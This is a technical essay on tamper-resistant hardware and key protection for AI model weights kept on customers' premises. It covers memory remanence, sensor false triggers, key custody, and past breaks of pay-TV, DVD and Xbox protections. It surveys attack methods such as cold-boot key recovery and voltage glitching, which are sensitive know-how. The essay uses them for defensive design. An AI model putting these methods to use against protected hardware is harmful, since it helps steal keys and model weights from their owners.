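The 4758 avoids this problem because its working memory is in the same sealed package as its keys, and the tamper response erases both. If the key is in an HSM and the accelerators are elsewhere in the rack, the response must also reach the accelerators, at least to cut their power, and the designer must be certain that their memory loses its contents without power.

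### Memory that keeps its contents

Memory often keeps a trace of its contents, called remanence, after it loses power or is overwritten. According to IBM's policy for the 4765, working memory takes milliseconds to empty without power, but researchers have measured much longer times on ordinary computers.

For *Lest We Remember* (2008), Halderman, Schoen and colleagues tested the DRAM in six computers made between 1999 and 2007. They filled the memory with a known pattern, stopped refreshing it or cut its power for varying periods, and counted the bits that had changed. At normal operating temperatures, the fastest memory to decay lost all its data in about 2.5 seconds, and the slowest took an average of 35 seconds. Chips refresh their memory every few milliseconds to make errors extremely rare, but most cells hold their charge thousands of times longer.

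Cold greatly extended these times. At about −50 °C, fewer than 1 per cent of bits typically decayed in ten minutes without power. Only 0.17 per cent of the tested bits in one module had changed after an hour in liquid nitrogen.

The team used this effect to recover keys from several popular disk encryption products, including Microsoft's BitLocker and Apple's FileVault. Most security experts at the time assumed that memory empties almost at once when a computer loses power, although Microsoft had reportedly considered the risk when it designed BitLocker. To save time, many programs stored values calculated from the key next to the key itself. This made recovery easier, because the researchers could use the redundant information in these values to correct errors. Even with 10 per cent of the bits wrong, they could reconstruct nearly any 128-bit key for AES, the standard encryption algorithm,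 within a few seconds.

Halderman and colleagues suggested several defences, such as overwriting keys as soon as a program finishes with them, not storing values calculated from them, and fixing the memory chips in place. They knew of no simple remedy, because a key in active use has to be stored somewhere. Sensors that clear the memory when the case opens or the temperature falls would help, but they need their own backup power and would add considerable cost to a PC.

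They also suggest applying the small-key principle to working memory. If the processor encrypts everything it writes to memory with a key that does not survive a reset or power loss, the encrypted contents can safely remain in memory. For a terabyte of weights, this is far more practical than overwriting.

The newest machine in the study dates from 2007, so its data-retention times do not apply directly to the memory in a current accelerator. Newer and denser memory lost its data faster in these tests, but the researchers noted that manufacturers also want memory that holds data longer, because refreshing it less often saves power.

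### Keys that burn in

Static RAM has a different weakness. Holding the same value for a long time slightly changes a cell's transistors, so the cell tends to return to that value when it next receives power. *Low Cost Attacks on Tamper Resistant Devices* (Anderson and Kuhn, 1997) reports that this happened in a bank's security module from the late 1980s. The lid switches cut power to the key memory as intended, but when the researchers examined the memory on power-up, the master keys were almost intact. About 5 to 10 per cent of the bits were wrong. This figure is an estimate, because the researchers were not allowed to copy the keys and compare them exactly.

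The designers had assumed that memory without power holds no secrets. The key format also made recovery easier, because each byte contained a check bit, meant to catch loading errors, that narrowed down where the wrong bits were. The researchers estimated that this reduced the work of recovering a key from about 2⁵⁰ operations to between 2³⁰ and 2⁴⁰, which an attacker with modest equipment could manage even in 1997. They advised banks to destroy old modules carefully rather than throw them out.

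The 4758's software countered burn-in by periodically inverting the stored secrets, so that each memory cell spent about as long holding a 0 as a 1. In the 4765, IBM moved the inversion into the memory chip, where untrustworthy software cannot interfere with it.

Inverting keys in memory does not by itself protect them from the attacks reported in 2008. The disk encryption program Loop-AES kept a normal and an inverted copy of its keys in DRAM and regularly swapped them. This dealt with burn-in, but both copies survived a brief loss of power, and Halderman and colleagues found that having both made the keys easier to identify and errors easier to correct. A module therefore needs to erase its keys quickly if someone tries to steal them, as well as invert them regularly to limit burn-in.

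Static RAM, too, can keep its contents without power when it is cold. According to *Tamper Resistance*, they can last for several seconds below about −20 °C, or for minutes at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Smith and Weingart add that cold static RAM can keep its data even when the circuit has connected its power line to ground. Crowbarring alone is therefore not enough, and the 4758's temperature sensor has to trigger the erasure before the memory gets that cold. The 4765 has sensors on and off the chip, in case an attacker cools only part of the module.

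These limits depend on the memory chip. Weingart reports that IBM tested the static RAM in its design to confirm that the circuit erased it. Anderson warns that remanence varies unpredictably even within a product line, so a module might pass the test with chips bought one year and fail with the same make bought the next. Memory manufacturers have little reason to control a property that most customers never notice. A maker of secure modules would have to repeat the test whenever it buys new chips.

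After 2008, many designers moved sensitive data into static RAM on the processor chip, where it fades quickly once power is lost, even in the cold. This assumed that the on-chip memory would lose power along with the rest of the machine. *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance* (2026) summarises later work, including Voltboot, a technique in which researchers kept that memory powered through a restart and recovered its contents. The 4758's circuit counters this kind of threat by grounding the supply and isolating the other lines. The 2026 paper also cites evidence that secrets can imprint on static RAM quickly during normal use, which suggests that burn-in can affect even keys that are stored for less than years.

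### Erasing, overwriting and destroying

Weingart considers cutting the power a reliable way to remove data from RAM if the designer has guarded against cold, radiation and burn-in. Government specifications have traditionally preferred overwriting the data.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping the power | A circuit grounds the memory's supply | Remanence can preserve the data |
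| Overwriting | A circuit writes all zeros, then all ones, several times | It needs time and reliable power, which an attack may remove |
| Physical destruction | A device in the module destroys the memory chip | It adds weight, cost and shipping hazards |

Overwriting suits planned work, such as retiring a server, when there is time and the power is on. It is a poor emergency response for a terabyte of weights, which takes 200 seconds to overwrite in the example. On flash, it may also leave data behind. In 2005 Sergei Skorobogatov extracted data from microcontroller flash memory that had supposedly been erased, which is another good reason to store only encrypted data there.

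An attack could also be fast enough to disable the erasing circuit before the circuit can act. Weingart believed that an intruder could then have between a few seconds and a minute to restore power to the memory. A chip that destroys itself would remove that chance if the destruction starts in time.

Weingart calls physical destruction the only completely reliable method, and says the effect might barely show on the surface of a metal package. According to Anderson, some military devices seal memory chips in steel cans with a charge of thermite, a mixture that burns at very high temperature, measured to destroy the chip without releasing gas. Armed forces can accept such charges in their equipment, but a hospital or bank that wants to run an AI model on its own premises probably would not, and its insurer might object too. For encrypted weights in storage, clearing a well-protected 32-byte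 key achieves nearly the same result without the hazard.

Owners sometimes want to destroy secrets when no attack has happened. The 4765 has a wire that a customer can remove to erase the card before it leaves the site for repair or replacement. IBM can also help create a signed command that makes a specific card erase itself. A similar command could let a developer withdraw a model from a customer, but a customer who wanted to keep the model could stop the command from arriving.

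### What a response leaves behind

A module that has erased its keys can no longer prove its identity. The 4758 signs messages with a private key so that a remote party can check that they come from a genuine, untampered card. After a tamper response, a damaged card might still run the same application software, but it cannot produce a signature that the remote party would accept. A developer could notice this without sending an inspector to the customer's building.

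Smith and Weingart had little confidence in inspection. They feared that a skilled attacker could open a card, alter it and reassemble it well enough to fool trained analysts. The person best placed to inspect the card might also be the attacker.

A missing signature may mean that the card erased its keys or that someone unplugged it. The 4765 records the type of tamper event in registers that the host computer can read. The card then stays in reset until someone removes its batteries, and new batteries do not bring it back into service. It also contains a diagnostic program that becomes available only after erasure, so engineers can investigate with the customer's permission. With earlier models, they had to take the card apart, which destroyed traces of what had happened. These records help an honest owner, but a developer who distrusts the customer can't rely on them, because the customer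 controls the host computer that reads them.

No one can safely return an erased card to service. Cold storage or a clumsy battery change can trigger erasure in a card that nobody has attacked. Smith and Weingart argue that such a card is impossible to tell from an attacker's reconstruction, because someone who has opened a card can study and copy everything left in it. They designed a way to revive erased cards, with a new certificate that warned of the card's history, but IBM's product team decided not to offer it. The 4765 dropped the feature altogether.

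All this evidence depends on the sensors detecting the intrusion. If they miss it, the card keeps its keys and continues to sign messages as a genuine, untampered device.

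## False triggers and missed attacks

A tamper sensor can miss an attack, so that the module keeps working with an intruder inside. It can also respond when nobody has attacked, so that the owner loses the keys because of a cold night or a flat battery. Making the sensor more sensitive catches more intruders but also causes more false triggers. *Tamper Resistance* points out that burglar alarms involve the same trade-off.

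In one extreme case, researchers tried a radio system for detecting tampering in a desktop computer. With the fan running, the system missed most of the needles inserted to test it when its threshold was set high enough to stop the false alarms.

Some sensors both trigger falsely and miss attacks. Weingart describes plastic sheets that produce an electric charge under pressure. Ordinary vibration can set them off, yet they may not detect a slow puncture. Sunrise light through a window has tripped infrared motion sensors, which would probably not detect a tool at room temperature. Weingart says designers often need to pair different types of motion sensors, because each type fails under different conditions.

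Pairing two sensors helps only if the designer decides what to do when just one of them detects an attack. Suppose each independently misses 10 per cent of attacks. If either sensor can set off the response, the pair misses only 1 per cent, but a false trigger from either one also sets it off. If both must trigger, false triggers almost disappear, but the pair misses 19 per cent.

### Putting a price on each error

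An owner can compare the two errors by their expected yearly loss:

loss = *N* × [*f* × *Lf* + *a* × *m* × *Lm*]

- *N* is the number of devices.
- *f* is the number of false triggers per device per year.
- *a* is the number of attacks per device per year.
- *m* is the share of attacks that the sensors miss.
- *Lf* is the loss from one false trigger, and *Lm* the loss from one missed attack.

A stricter sensor lowers *m* and raises *f*. Making the sensor stricter is worthwhile as long as it reduces losses from missed attacks by more than it increases losses from false triggers.

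In an invented fleet of 10,000 devices, the yearly false-trigger rate *f* is 0.5 per cent, the yearly attack rate *a* is 0.01 per cent, and the share of attacks missed *m* is 10 per cent. An average year has 50 false triggers and one attack, which the sensors have a 90 per cent chance of detecting. Only 0.9 of the expected 50.9 responses, or under 2 per cent, are to real attacks. An engineer who finds an erased module would therefore be right to suspect an accident, even though the sensors catch most attacks. For half the responses to be to real attacks, *f* would have to fall to 0.009 per cent, or one false trigger in about 11,000 device-years.

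The number of false triggers an owner can tolerate depends on how much each response costs. Suppose a stolen model costs its developer $100 million, which is within the range of training costs that RAND cites. If the fleet misses 0.1 attacks a year, the expected loss is $10 million a year. A stricter sensor that halved the number of missed attacks would save $5 million a year.

- If a false trigger costs only a key that the developer can send again, with perhaps $2,000 of staff time and downtime, the 50 false triggers cost $100,000 a year. The $5 million saving would pay for 2,500 more of them, so the stricter sensor is worth having even if it wrongly erases a quarter of the fleet every year.
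- If a false trigger destroys a $30,000 accelerator, the 50 false triggers cost $1.5 million. The saving would pay for only 167 more, so the stricter sensor is worthwhile only if *f* stays below about 2.2 per cent.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose hardware that would let AI developers prove how they use their accelerators. They aim to keep false positives rare, and some versions would permanently disable an accelerator after tampering. As a rough guess, they say an extra cost of 1 to 2 per cent would be a significant burden in typical cases, or 5 per cent if regulations required the hardware. At a hypothetical false-trigger rate of 0.5 per cent a year, destroyed accelerators alone would cost about 2 per cent of the hardware's price over four years. That would use up the typical allowance without counting the cost of the sensors.

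### What the formula leaves out

Apart from *N*, the quantities are hard to measure. To show with 95 per cent confidence that *f* is below 0.5 per cent, a manufacturer needs about 600 device-years without a false trigger, far more than a laboratory prototype can accumulate. The radio system had no false alarms in a ten-day test in a server, but the researchers had chosen the threshold to give that result. Even without that choice, ten days without a false alarm would be compatible with a true rate of more than 100 a year.

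Nobody can count missed attacks in the field, because they set off no alarm. Laboratories estimate *m* by attacking the device themselves, but real attackers look for routes the laboratory overlooked. For anyone who knew of the unguarded connection in the British PIN terminals, *m* was close to 100 per cent. The attack rate *a* also depends on what the device holds, so a module that was rarely attacked when it held PINs may be attacked much more often once it holds a leading model's weights.

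The formula also adds up losses as if each theft did separate damage. This is roughly true for banks that hold different keys. But if all 10,000 devices hold the same model, the first theft does most of the harm, so the developer should care most about the chance of at least one missed attack. In the example, that chance is about 9.5 per cent a year, or nearly 40 per cent over five years.

### Cold holds and flat batteries

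According to *Tamper Resistance*, vibration, power surges and electromagnetic interference can all cause problems for a module's alarms, but temperature is the worst. Cold preserves the contents of memory, so a secure module has to treat it as a possible attack, but aircraft holds can also get as cold as −40 °C. A more accurate thermometer would not help, because a thief's cooling equipment and a cargo flight can produce the same temperature.

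The manufacturer's limits leave a narrow margin. IBM (1997) told owners of the first 4758 to keep it between −15 °C and 60 °C to protect its device key, which proves the card is genuine. For the 4769, a later card in the same line, IBM (2021) gives separate limits for storage and shipping.

| Equipment or place | Lowest temperature | Highest temperature |
|---|---|---|
| IBM 4758, storage | −15 °C | 60 °C |
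| IBM 4769, storage | 1 °C | 60 °C |
| IBM 4769, shipping | −34 °C | 60 °C |
| Aircraft hold, coldest case | −40 °C | |
| Military equipment, required rating | −55 °C | 155 °C |

The coldest holds are therefore below the limits of both cards. IBM recommends shipping the 4769 in its original box, with foam and bags of heat-retaining gel that the sender first keeps at room temperature. It gives the same advice to travellers who put the card in an aircraft hold or leave it in a parked car. For the 4764, an earlier model, IBM specifies an insulated box with gel packs and warns that conditions outside the limits can make the card permanently inoperable. The packaging reduces false triggers without loosening the sensor's limits, but only if the sender uses it.

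Anderson and his colleagues bought cryptographic modules on eBay that did not work when they arrived. He mentions this while discussing cold aircraft holds, but he gives no numbers and does not establish the cause. The sellers might have let the batteries run down or erased the modules deliberately.

Military equipment must work at −55 °C, far below the temperature at which static RAM begins to keep its contents without power. A sensor that erased keys at −20 °C would destroy them in equipment that was working normally, so designers need an erasure method that works in the cold. This is one reason some military devices physically destroy their memory chips.

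Batteries are another source of false triggers. The 4769 erases its protected memory if it loses battery power, so an engineer must connect a USB cable to keep the memory powered before changing the batteries. The card warns its owner when the voltage falls below 2.75 volts and treats the batteries as dead below 2 volts. According to IBM's *POWER7 information*, any short in the 4764's battery circuit causes a tamper event, so laying the card on a metal surface or touching its circuits with metal tools could trigger one.

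Other manufacturers give similar warnings. Entrust's *Physical security of the HSM* says that an engineer who replaces the fans in certain modules with the mains power off must fit the new ones within an hour, or the module may register tampering. Thales' *HSM Alarm Codes* includes a warning that a module is overheating and needs cooling to avoid a tamper response. It also lists a code for a hard tamper of indeterminate cause, so the manufacturer's own diagnostics cannot always distinguish an accident from an attack.

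The manufacturers don't say how often the failures in these warnings occur, and banks have little reason to publicise outages caused by their own security equipment. The 0.5 per cent in the example might be too high for a well-run data centre or too low for a clinic with a broken air conditioner.

In the 4769's manual, IBM tells travellers that the card has no X-ray tamper sensor, whereas the 4758 was designed to detect radiation attacks. IBM does not explain the difference. Leaving out the sensor removes a possible source of false triggers at airport security, but also a defence against attackers who use X-rays to burn keys into memory.

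### Warnings, resets and erasure

A module can limit the damage from false triggers by reserving erasure for the clearest signs of attack, as the 4758 does for voltage and temperature. *The IBM 4758 Secure Cryptographic Coprocessor Hardware Architecture and Physical Security* (Weingart, 1999) describes a similar distinction for the battery, where a low charge produces a warning and only a failure triggers erasure. All the card's sensors also had to use little battery power, because faster drain makes a flat battery more likely.

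The 4765 has four grades of response. The most severe, which IBM calls a hard tamper, follows penetration of the sensing mesh, a very high voltage, an extreme temperature or a temperature that changes too fast. Moderate heat or overvoltage causes a soft tamper, which holds the card in reset until conditions return to normal. A low battery or removal of the card from its slot produces a warning, but after a removal the owner's software can erase the secrets when it next starts. This lets a bank that often services its machines ignore a removal that a military user would treat as theft.

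A milder response, such as holding the card in reset, saves money only if the secrets stay safe during it. The card still holds its keys, so the designer has to be sure that nobody can read them during reset.

FIPS 140 describes two ways to handle abnormal voltage or temperature. Under environmental failure protection, the module has circuits that detect these conditions and respond by shutting down or erasing secrets. Under environmental failure testing, a laboratory pushes the module outside its normal range and checks that its secrets do not leak. Level 3 accepts either, but level 4 requires the protection circuits, according to atsec's *High-level Summary of New/Updated Requirements* (2020).

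A module that relies on testing needs no temperature sensor, so a cold flight cannot make it erase its keys. Its security depends on whether the laboratory tested the conditions an attacker would create. A customer who holds the weights controls the room's power and cooling and can vary them for months, so sensor-based protection is safer despite its false triggers.

### Backups and shared custody

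GCSB (2025), New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, writes in the government's security manual that an effective tamper response "essentially renders the HSM unusable". Owners can accept this if they have a copy of the keys elsewhere. For example, Thales modules erase themselves after three failed attempts to log in as the security officer, and Thales' *Comparison of Destruction/Denial Actions* tells owners to restore their keys from a backup.

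A false trigger costs more with IBM's 4769. The card cannot work without its device key, so a triggered sensor makes it permanently inoperable, whether the cause was an attack or an accident. The bank can still load its own master key from backup, but it needs a new card, so *Lf* includes the price of the card as well as the time spent reloading the key.

A backup also gives thieves a second target. Staff loaded the master key into early modules by plugging a memory chip into a socket or typing a string of numbers at a console. A dishonest employee could take the chip home and read it, or copy down the numbers.

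Banks responded with shared custody, dividing the master key into two or three parts held by different departments. One common way to combine two parts is to compare them bit by bit and write 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. If both parts are random, a custodian who sees only one learns nothing about the key. The module combines the parts, and no single person should hold the whole key.

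In practice, the managers who held the key parts often ignored the manual and gave them all to the maintenance engineer. In the laptop case, they typed the keys in at his request. Anderson blames status as well as convenience. He says senior men used to regard typing as women's work, and many still think technical tasks are beneath them. He also found paper master keys for a cash machine in a bank branch's correspondence file, where any of the staff could have looked them up.

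FIPS 140-3 makes the module enforce some of this discipline instead of leaving it to the manual. According to atsec, custodians who enter divided keys at levels 3 and 4 must use a trusted channel, which is a protected connection to the module. At level 4 they must also prove their identity in more than one way. These rules make it harder to put a logging laptop between the custodian and the module, but they cannot stop a manager from handing over both his password and his part of the key.

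Each false trigger therefore creates another opportunity to steal the key. If one reload in a thousand leaks it, the example's 50 false triggers add 0.05 thefts a year to the 0.1 from missed attacks. A stricter sensor that causes many more false triggers could increase total thefts, even though it catches more intruders.

Custodians had regular practice at reloading keys when every battery change erased them. Newer modules can keep their keys through a battery change, so years may pass between reloads. After a false trigger, a bank might discover that a custodian has left or that part of the key is missing. A yearly rehearsal on a spare module would reveal these problems before a real reload is needed.

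### Triggers set off on purpose

An attacker can stop a bank or hospital from working by deliberately setting off its tamper protections. Erasing a Thales module after three failed logins protects it against password guessing, but also lets anyone who can reach the login destroy the keys. A longer delay after each wrong password would slow guessing too, without letting a stranger erase anything.

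The 4765's remote erase command is harder to abuse, because nobody can create one without IBM's cooperation. Anyone standing next to the card can still erase it by removing a wire. This difference is reasonable, because a person with physical access could just as easily smash the card, while a network attacker who could send the command might erase thousands of cards at once.

Such an attack could also defeat an owner's backups. Spare modules protect against failures one at a time, but a cooling failure or an attack could erase every module in a room. The formula gives the same result for 50 false triggers spread over a year as for 50 in one afternoon, although the second could close a bank. Owners can reduce this risk by keeping a spare module at another site, with its own power and cooling, and by limiting who can reach the equipment.

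Frequent false triggers can also hide real attacks. If 98 per cent of responses are accidents, staff get used to reloading the key without investigating. They might then do the same when an intruder's first attempt trips a sensor, which would let the intruder try again.

### When the key belongs to the developer

Controls on nuclear weapons have to prevent the same pair of errors. American specialists call this requirement "always/never" because a weapon must always work when the proper authority orders its use and must never work otherwise. A lock that prevents unauthorized use may also jam when someone needs the weapon. One government bears the consequences of both errors, so it has a reason to balance them.

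When customers hold the weights, the developer loses most from a missed attack, while the customer loses service after a false trigger. A developer that sets the threshold alone will therefore tend to make it too strict, and the customer will want it looser. They could settle this in the contract, for example by having the developer pay for downtime and replacement hardware after false triggers. The developer would then bear the losses from both kinds of error.

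Where the site has a network connection, recovery can be easier than in a bank, because the developer can check the hardware and send the key again. The developer should still count each customer's requests. Suppose the 10,000 devices belong to 100 customers with 100 devices each. At 0.5 per cent a year, a customer expects one false trigger every two years. If triggers are independent, the chance of four or more in a year is about 0.2 per cent, so a developer that investigated every customer with that many would investigate an innocent one only about once in six years. But a broken air conditioner could trigger several devices at once, so a cluster of triggers justifies an inquiry but doesn't prove theft.

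An isolated site cannot get a new key this way. Some customers want local models because their site has no internet connection, and a false trigger there stops the model until someone brings a replacement key. If that takes three days and each day costs $50,000, *Lf* is $150,000. If every site in the fleet were isolated, the example's 50 false triggers a year would cost $7.5 million, compared with $10 million for missed attacks. The sensor that halves *m* would then be worthwhile only if *f* stayed below about 0.8 per cent.

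The bank's solution fits this case badly because a customer whose staff hold all the parts of the key can combine them and decrypt the model without touching a sensor. The developer could employ one of the custodians on site, so that neither side can rebuild the key alone, but a single absent custodian could then prolong an outage. A threshold scheme in which any two of three parts can rebuild the key would allow for one absence. However, if two developer employees and one customer employee each held a part, the developer's employees could rebuild the key without the customer, and the customer's employee could rebuild it with the help of either one.

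A spare module that already holds the key would restore service faster, and the customer would never see the key. But the spare must detect tampering while in storage, possibly for years, and the customer could attack it without interrupting the working system. The developer would have to inspect it or receive regular proof that it is still intact, which is difficult at a site with no network connection.

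## When the customer is the opponent

A bank that keeps its keys in an HSM wants the module to stay secure because the keys protect the bank's own money. It can also lock the computer room, log visitors and watch the service engineer. A satellite television company cannot guard its cards this way, because it sends them to millions of homes, and some of the people who live there want to extract the secret inside. Makers of game consoles and film players have the same problem, as does an AI developer that delivers encrypted weights to a customer's own hardware.

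In their 1996 paper *Tamper Resistance*, Ross Anderson and Markus Kuhn thought the critical question about any protected device was whether an opponent could be alone with it. If not, fairly simple measures may be enough. They were most interested in opponents who could be alone with several samples, because someone with spares can ruin a few. A Cambridge team reverse engineered Intel's 80386 processor in two weeks, and such work usually takes about six chips. A tamper response that destroys the secrets in one device does little to stop someone who owns many. The designers of American nuclear weapons assumed that a renegade government would sacrifice some stolen bombs to get one that worked.

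Kuhn tested the Dallas DS5002FP, a chip used in payment terminals and pay-TV equipment. A European signals security agency had described chips of this series as the most secure processors on general sale. The chip encrypted everything it stored in external memory, and an external alarm could make it erase its key. Its designers and evaluators had not considered an opponent who leaves the chip intact and learns from how it reacts to altered memory. The chip encrypted data one byte at a time, so there were few possibilities to try for each byte. Kuhn recovered the secrets of several pay-TV systems in less than three months, using a circuit that cost under $100 and a test clip that cost about $200.

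Anderson and Kuhn concluded that a prudent engineer plans for the loss of a moderate number of devices and makes sure the loss isn't a disaster. A senior government agency official who had read a draft agreed that no chip can keep its contents from a capable and motivated opponent, and that protection can only add cost and delay.

### One key in millions of cards

Pay-TV shows what happens when designers ignore this advice. Anderson describes the systems of the early 1990s in another chapter of his textbook, *Copyright and DRM* (2020). The broadcaster scrambled the picture, and a set-top box in the home restored it with a short key, called a control word, that changed every half-second or so. A chip card in the box calculated each control word from messages in the broadcast:

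control word = MAC(*K*; *M*₁, *M*₂, *M*₃, *M*₄)

*K* is a master key inside the card, and the four *M*s are consecutive messages. MAC stands for message authentication code, a calculation that requires the key. Broadcasters put the secrets in the card because, unlike a box, it was cheap to replace after a successful attack. They could also switch off a card by naming it in a message.

Everyone received the same broadcast, so every card had to produce the same control words, and operators often gave all the cards the same *K*. Anyone who extracted *K* from one card could make any number of counterfeits, a textbook class break. By contrast, a criminal who breaks a bank card can steal only from that card's account.

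Pirates could sometimes get around a card's protection without opening it. Someone bought a second-hand PC and recovered one operator's deleted subscriber system, including the master keys, from its hard disk. Enthusiasts then wrote software that imitated a card and ignored commands to switch off. Other viewers cancelled their subscriptions but kept their genuine cards, and used a device that blocked commands to switch off the card.

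Some of the most determined attackers could not buy the product. For years, viewers across Europe watched *Star Trek* on British satellite broadcasts, until the broadcaster encrypted it in 1993. German viewers then had no legal way to subscribe. Anderson writes that this motivated many young computer science and engineering students to look for weaknesses in the system. A developer that declines to sell its model in some countries will give people there a similar motive.

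### Switching keys and replacing cards

A new card cost the operator several dollars per subscriber, and most subscriptions cost less than $20 a month, so operators did not want to replace cards more than once a year. Pirates copied each new card within months.

Operators therefore put spare keys and algorithms in the cards. When pirate cards appeared on the market, the operator broadcast a command that switched the genuine cards to a spare, and the pirates' customers lost their picture. This defense assumed that an attacker could read only the keys in use. Oliver Kömmerling, a chip analyst, defeated it by making a card's processor output its whole memory, including the spares.

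Operators next broadcast messages that the card ran as a program. They bought pirate cards, looked for small differences from the genuine ones, and sent calculations that only a genuine card would get right. Kuhn, in *Attacks on Pay-TV Access Control Systems*, thought this tactic worked for only a few days. He preferred better key management, which limits how many cards a break affects.

Eurocrypt, a European pay-TV system, arranged its keys as a tree with the current master key at the top. Each card held its own key and the group keys on the path from it to the top. To cut off one card, the operator broadcast new keys, encrypted so that every other card could read them. This took about two messages per level of the tree. Ten million customers need 24 levels (2²⁴ is about 16.8 million), so the operator could change the master key for everyone in fewer than 50 messages, which takes about five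 seconds at the usual ten messages a second. Sending a separate message to each of five million subscribers would take almost six days.

Kuhn proposed a different scheme, with 300 keys in ten rows of 30. Each card holds one key from each row, and the operator can send updates under any key that the pirates do not have. If the pirates open 20 cards, the share of genuine cards whose ten keys are all compromised is

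(1 − (1 − 1/30)²⁰)¹⁰ ≈ 0.0008

or 0.08 per cent. An operator with ten million subscribers would have to replace about 8,000 cards. With a single shared key, it would have to replace all ten million. Both schemes work only if the operator finds out which keys the pirates have, and Kuhn expected any such business to watch the pirate market routinely.

IBM set a stricter goal for the 4758. According to *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor*, one of the project's aims was that breaking one device should not breach another. Each card generates its own identity key, so someone who opened a few cards would learn nothing about the rest. IBM could do this because each owner had different secrets to protect, whereas every pay-TV card had to unlock the same programme. Yet the research behind the 4758 began in the 1980s as a way to stop software piracy, where the customer is also the opponent.

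### Lawsuits and private detectives

By mid-1995, Sky, Britain's main satellite broadcaster, was losing 5 per cent of its revenue to pirate cards, mostly sold by mail order from Dublin. Irish law did not yet forbid the trade, and the industry lost a lawsuit there against a pirate. It lobbied for European legislation to override Irish law, but that took years. Several of the laboratories that pirates hired to analyse chips were in Canada, which did not ban counterfeit cards until 2002.

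Better chips made the law more useful against pirates. Once manufacturers built proprietary encryption algorithms into the card's circuits, a pirate had to reconstruct thousands of logic gates, and only a handful of laboratories could do that. The industry hired many of them as consultants or sponsored them, watched the others, and then went after the main commercial pirates. Chris Cary paid a Canadian company $105,000 to reverse engineer Sky's card and sold copies through a front company in Ireland. Sky's consultants placed a spy in his Dublin office, and she photocopied documents showing that he ran the business from Britain. The British authorities declined to prosecute, so Sky brought a private case and won a conviction. Cary absconded from an open prison, and Sky's detectives found him in New Zealand.

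Anderson calls legal enforcement the last link in the chain. The hardware reduced the number of people who could break a card to few enough for lawyers to pursue. Pirates also had to advertise, so operators could buy their products and identify their customers. One cable station offered viewers a free T-shirt but hid the telephone number from everyone with a genuine card, so everyone who called was using a pirate card.

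Some of this should work for model weights. A developer's customers are organisations that sign contracts, own property and can be sued. But a thief who wants the model for private use has no reason to advertise, and a foreign intelligence service does not fear a lawsuit.

### Discs, displays and revocation

Hollywood would not release its best films on DVD without copy protection, so the designers added a scrambling system in a hurry. Its keys were 40 bits long to comply with American export rules, but the design was so poor that breaking one took about as much work as guessing a 16-bit key. Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, reverse engineered the system and wrote a program to unscramble discs. Lawyers won injunctions against people who posted the program, but the injunctions made it spread faster. A Norwegian court acquitted Johansen on appeal in 2003.

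Player manufacturers had little reason to help. Customers liked players that could ignore the regional restrictions on discs, but the most insecure player would have attracted Hollywood's lawyers. According to Anderson, every manufacturer therefore wanted to have "the second most insecure player on the market". Companies that sell AI accelerators to customers and security assurances to developers could face similar pressure.

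The next generation of discs, Blu-ray and HD DVD, used a system called AACS that could revoke players. Each player had its own set of keys, and each disc had a block of data from which only approved players could calculate the disc's key. If a player's keys leaked, the licensing body could exclude that player from the blocks on later discs. In early 2007 hobbyists extracted keys through software players on PCs and posted one of them online. In April the licensing body revoked the compromised players, and their makers issued updates. By 17 May, about a week before the first discs with the new key reached shops, hobbyists were reporting that they had it too. Revocation also did nothing to protect discs already sold, because nobody could change them.

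HDCP, which encrypts the signal between a player and a screen, had a more serious weakness. Each device had its own keys, but the licensing authority calculated all of them from one master secret. In 2001 the cryptographers Scott Crosby, Ian Goldberg and colleagues warned that an attacker could reconstruct this secret from the keys of about 40 devices. Someone published the secret in September 2010, and Intel, which had developed HDCP, confirmed that it was genuine. Separate keys then no longer isolated devices from one another, and revoking a device achieved little, because anyone with the master secret could generate keys that appeared on no revocation list.

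### The Xbox One

Microsoft's Xbox One shows how long a consumer device can resist attack when its designers treat the owner as the attacker from the beginning. In *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Tony Chen of Microsoft (2019) described the console's defences and reported that people had eventually managed to run pirated games on every earlier console, whereas the Xbox One and Sony's PlayStation 4 had both gone almost six years without being broken.

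*Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), by the firmware company 3mdeb, describes Microsoft's reasoning about console security. Manufacturers sell consoles below cost and earn the money back on games, so piracy threatens the whole business. Microsoft trusted only the main processor chip, whose features were too small for an owner to modify at a sensible price. It assumed that an attacker could watch or replace everything else, including the disk and the working memory. The processor decrypted each game and encrypted it again under a different key before writing it to memory. Each key was available only during the stage of start-up that needed it. Microsoft aimed to make an attack cost more than ten games, or about $600, rather than to stop every attack.

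Microsoft could also replace the software. According to RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), a summary of a reverse-engineering conference talk, Microsoft signed each layer separately and changed the keys between versions, so breaking one version did not open the next. Microsoft could not replace the small program that runs first when the console starts, because it was burned permanently into the processor.

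In March 2026, a little over twelve years after the console went on sale, security researcher Markus Gaasedelen showed in the talk that he had defeated that program. Its designers had hardened it against sudden disturbances in the power supply, but two precisely timed disturbances got past their checks. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) reports that the flaw cannot be patched because it is in the silicon, and that the attack lets someone run unauthorised code at every level and decrypt games. KitGuru's *after 12 years the xbox one has been hacked* adds that Gaasedelen claimed the finding only for the original 2013 model.

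Twelve years is much longer than an AI model is likely to stay among the best, so a defence that held for a quarter of that time might protect most of a model's commercial value. But the Xbox One had two advantages that weights lack. The $600 target made sense because breaking a console saved its owner the price of some games, whereas a leading model justifies a far larger attack budget. Stolen weights also run on any suitable accelerator, while a game decrypted on one console won't run on other consoles, which accept only software that Microsoft has signed.

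Attacks may also be getting cheaper. In October 2026 someone reportedly broke the Nintendo Switch 2's protection with help from OpenAI's coding tool Codex (Mirchandani, 2026, *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do*). Hawking (2026), in *The Jailbreak Floodgates Are Opening for Sony's Playstation*, suspects that AI may also be behind a series of PlayStation jailbreaks. Microsoft set its cost target before such tools existed. Anyone who sets one now for customer-held weights has to guess what attackers will be able to do during the whole time the weights matter.

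### Models in phone apps

Developers have been shipping models to customers' devices for years, mostly small ones inside phone apps for tasks such as recognising faces or reading bank cards. In 2021 Zhichuang Sun and colleagues published *Mind Your Weight(s)*, the first large study of how well apps protected these models. They examined 46,753 popular Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that used machine learning. In 41 per cent of those, the model was in the app package with no protection. Where developers had protected the model, the researchers could still extract it in 66 per cent of cases with fairly simple techniques, usually because the app had to decrypt the model before using it.

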